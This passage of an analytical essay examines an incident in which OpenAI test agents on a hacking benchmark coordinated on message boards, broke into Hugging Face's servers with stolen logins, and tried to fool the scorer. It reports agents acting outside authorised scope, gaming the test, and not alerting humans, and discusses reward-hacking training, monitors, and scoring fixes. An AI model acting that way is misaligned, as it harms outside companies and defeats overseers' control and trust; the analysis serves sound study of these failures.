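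Many of these agents only vaguely hoped to find something useful, whereas Russell's coffee robot knew exactly what it would gain by disabling a person. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that the logs might contain "novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt at its exercise had failed. Another agent, which coordinated much of the group's work, hoped that Hugging Face might also supply the programs that ExploitGym asked agents to break into, because it could then replace them with easier ones. It recognised that this was unlikely and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and those programs, although its transcript ended soon afterwards.

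Hume's man stopped longing for the fruit once someone convinced him it did not taste good. Similarly, if OpenAI had told the agents that it would check only the flag, most would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face. They would probably have cheated in the simpler way, which would have spoiled the test without harming another company.

### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to label the reasons given by 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined the attack. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

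| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Login details or computers that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 percent of these agents, and solutions or records of earlier runs for about 30 percent. OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. The two accounts overlap, because a record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. But Wijk and colleagues point out that many agents were already confident their exercise was impossible, so they would have had little reason to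 look for its solution.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. The model sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences it, as when Anthropic's model cheated while its reasoning sounded calm. Here, though, the reasoning fits the agents' actions, since they spent days on projects to deceive the scorer.

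None of the reasons in the table is the agent's own survival, and some agents acted against their own survival. The group wanted to run experiments that would probably ruin the chances of any agent that tried them, so it recruited agents with little time left. One agent that still had plenty of time hesitated when others urged it to volunteer, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already obtained its flag the wrong way and believed the scorer would fail it. An agent with a strong survival instinct should have refused, but one that valued staying in operation only as a means to a passing score had little reason to refuse once it expected to fail.

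However, the pursuit of a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. They often shared discoveries that could not improve their own results, and some described this sharing as altruistic. Their objectives seem to have included some concern for the other agents, but most gave little or no weight to Hugging Face.

### Agents that held back

The transcripts show that many agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In July, before METR published its findings, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break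 things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. He may well have been right that it meant no damage.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether, concluding that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and that it should stay away. A different agent could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen login details.

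An agent also considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the group for permission, but another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email was the same one that had found the login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. It evidently had some limit on how it would treat people, but that limit did not rule out breaking into their company.

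No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting the problem was not their task or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Others raised their concerns with the group instead.

Concluding that the attack was wrong affected most of the agents about as little as the sentence "floods are bad" in its world model would affect the sluice machine. The exceptions show that such a conclusion can affect what an agent does, but the transcripts don't show why it stopped one agent completely and had almost no effect on hundreds of others.

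### What training had rewarded

The agents' instructions allowed only one method, so their willingness to use others must have come from somewhere else. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found several likely sources.

In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that displayed a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward for that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

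As with the sluice controller, each reward made the behavior that earned it more likely. CoinRun's designers correctly rewarded reaching the coin, but the network learned something else. OpenAI sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior, so its training selected partly for a willingness to break the rules.

The agents' readiness to help each other looks more like goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI had trained its models to divide up work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to situations where they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it, and agents that came across such notes began leaving their own. Wijk and colleagues mention similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

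This account of the training comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behavior arose, and they could not run the research model themselves.

### Where the attack could have been stopped

Better instructions would probably have prevented much of the attack. OpenAI later measured how often a model taking ExploitGym would break into systems outside the exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried.

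But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents are running. Suppose 2 percent of 20,000 agents, or 400, would otherwise break into an outside system. After the reduction, four still would. In July, one agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds followed once another agent had posted the method. Better instructions would also have made the others less likely to follow, so four such agents might have done much less damage than 700, but they could still have broken in.

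OpenAI could also have changed the objective by giving credit to agents that correctly reported an exercise as impossible. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and reporting an exercise as impossible scores 0.5 whether or not the report is correct. An agent with a 10 percent chance of fooling the scorer would score higher on average by giving up. But so would an agent with a 40 percent chance of solving its exercise honestly, and the test would then underestimate what the model can do. Lowering the credit to 0.2 would keep the second agent working, but an agent whose chance of fooling the scorer rose to 30 percent would cheat. Neither version would lower an agent's score for harming Hugging Face.

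Limits on the agents failed partly because people did not recognise what they were seeing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline, erased the messages, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up new message boards.

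The repairs blocked one route but left the agents with the same impossible exercises and the same reasons to look for help. Designers of the coffee robot would have the same problem if they penalised it for disabling people but not for locking doors. To prevent the July attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests halted until it understood why the agents had been writing to each other.

### Suleyman and McNamee

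Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, denies that AI agents have feelings or motives. He writes in Mint that they have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations" and are "designed to follow instructions and accomplish goals set by humans". Yet he cites the attack on Hugging Face as a danger and says the agents were able to "coordinate, deceive, escape and self-sacrifice".

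These claims are compatible if by "motivations" he means something an agent feels or was born with. The agents could keep working towards a passing score, and change their methods whenever one failed, without feeling anything. That is functional desire, and the attack required nothing more. But his description of agents as following instructions does not fit this case, because the agents did things their instructions prohibited, and many of them wrote that they knew it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

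Suleyman is mainly concerned that companies such as Anthropic train models to think they might be conscious. He argues that if the agents had also believed humans were unfairly imprisoning them, they might have tried to free themselves and become a catastrophic threat. This is plausible, since models are trained on human writing, which includes many accounts of prisoners who escape. But Wijk and colleagues list no such belief among the agents' reasons. A model that was certain it felt nothing would have had the same reasons to find out how the scorer worked, so Suleyman's advice would not have prevented this attack, though it might prevent a different one.

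Roger McNamee, a technology investor, thinks talk of agents going "rogue" lets their makers avoid responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* quotes him as writing that "software does exactly what its programming dictates" and that the models in the recent hacking incidents were programmed to hack and lie about it. This resembles Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are those of its programmer.

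McNamee is right that people made the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI chose a hacking test, turned off the safeguards, rewarded rule-breaking in training and restarted the test after an outage. But no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The agents developed that plan themselves, from a learned readiness to break rules and a false belief about the scorer. A program that does what its code and learned numbers determine can still do something that nobody at the company expected or wanted.

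Even if Suleyman and McNamee are both right that the agents have no inner life, the next group of agents given an impossible exercise would be just as likely to attack someone. McNamee's view could reduce the danger indirectly if courts and regulators adopted it. A company that expected to be held responsible for its agents' break-ins would have had a stronger reason to stop the test on 27 June.
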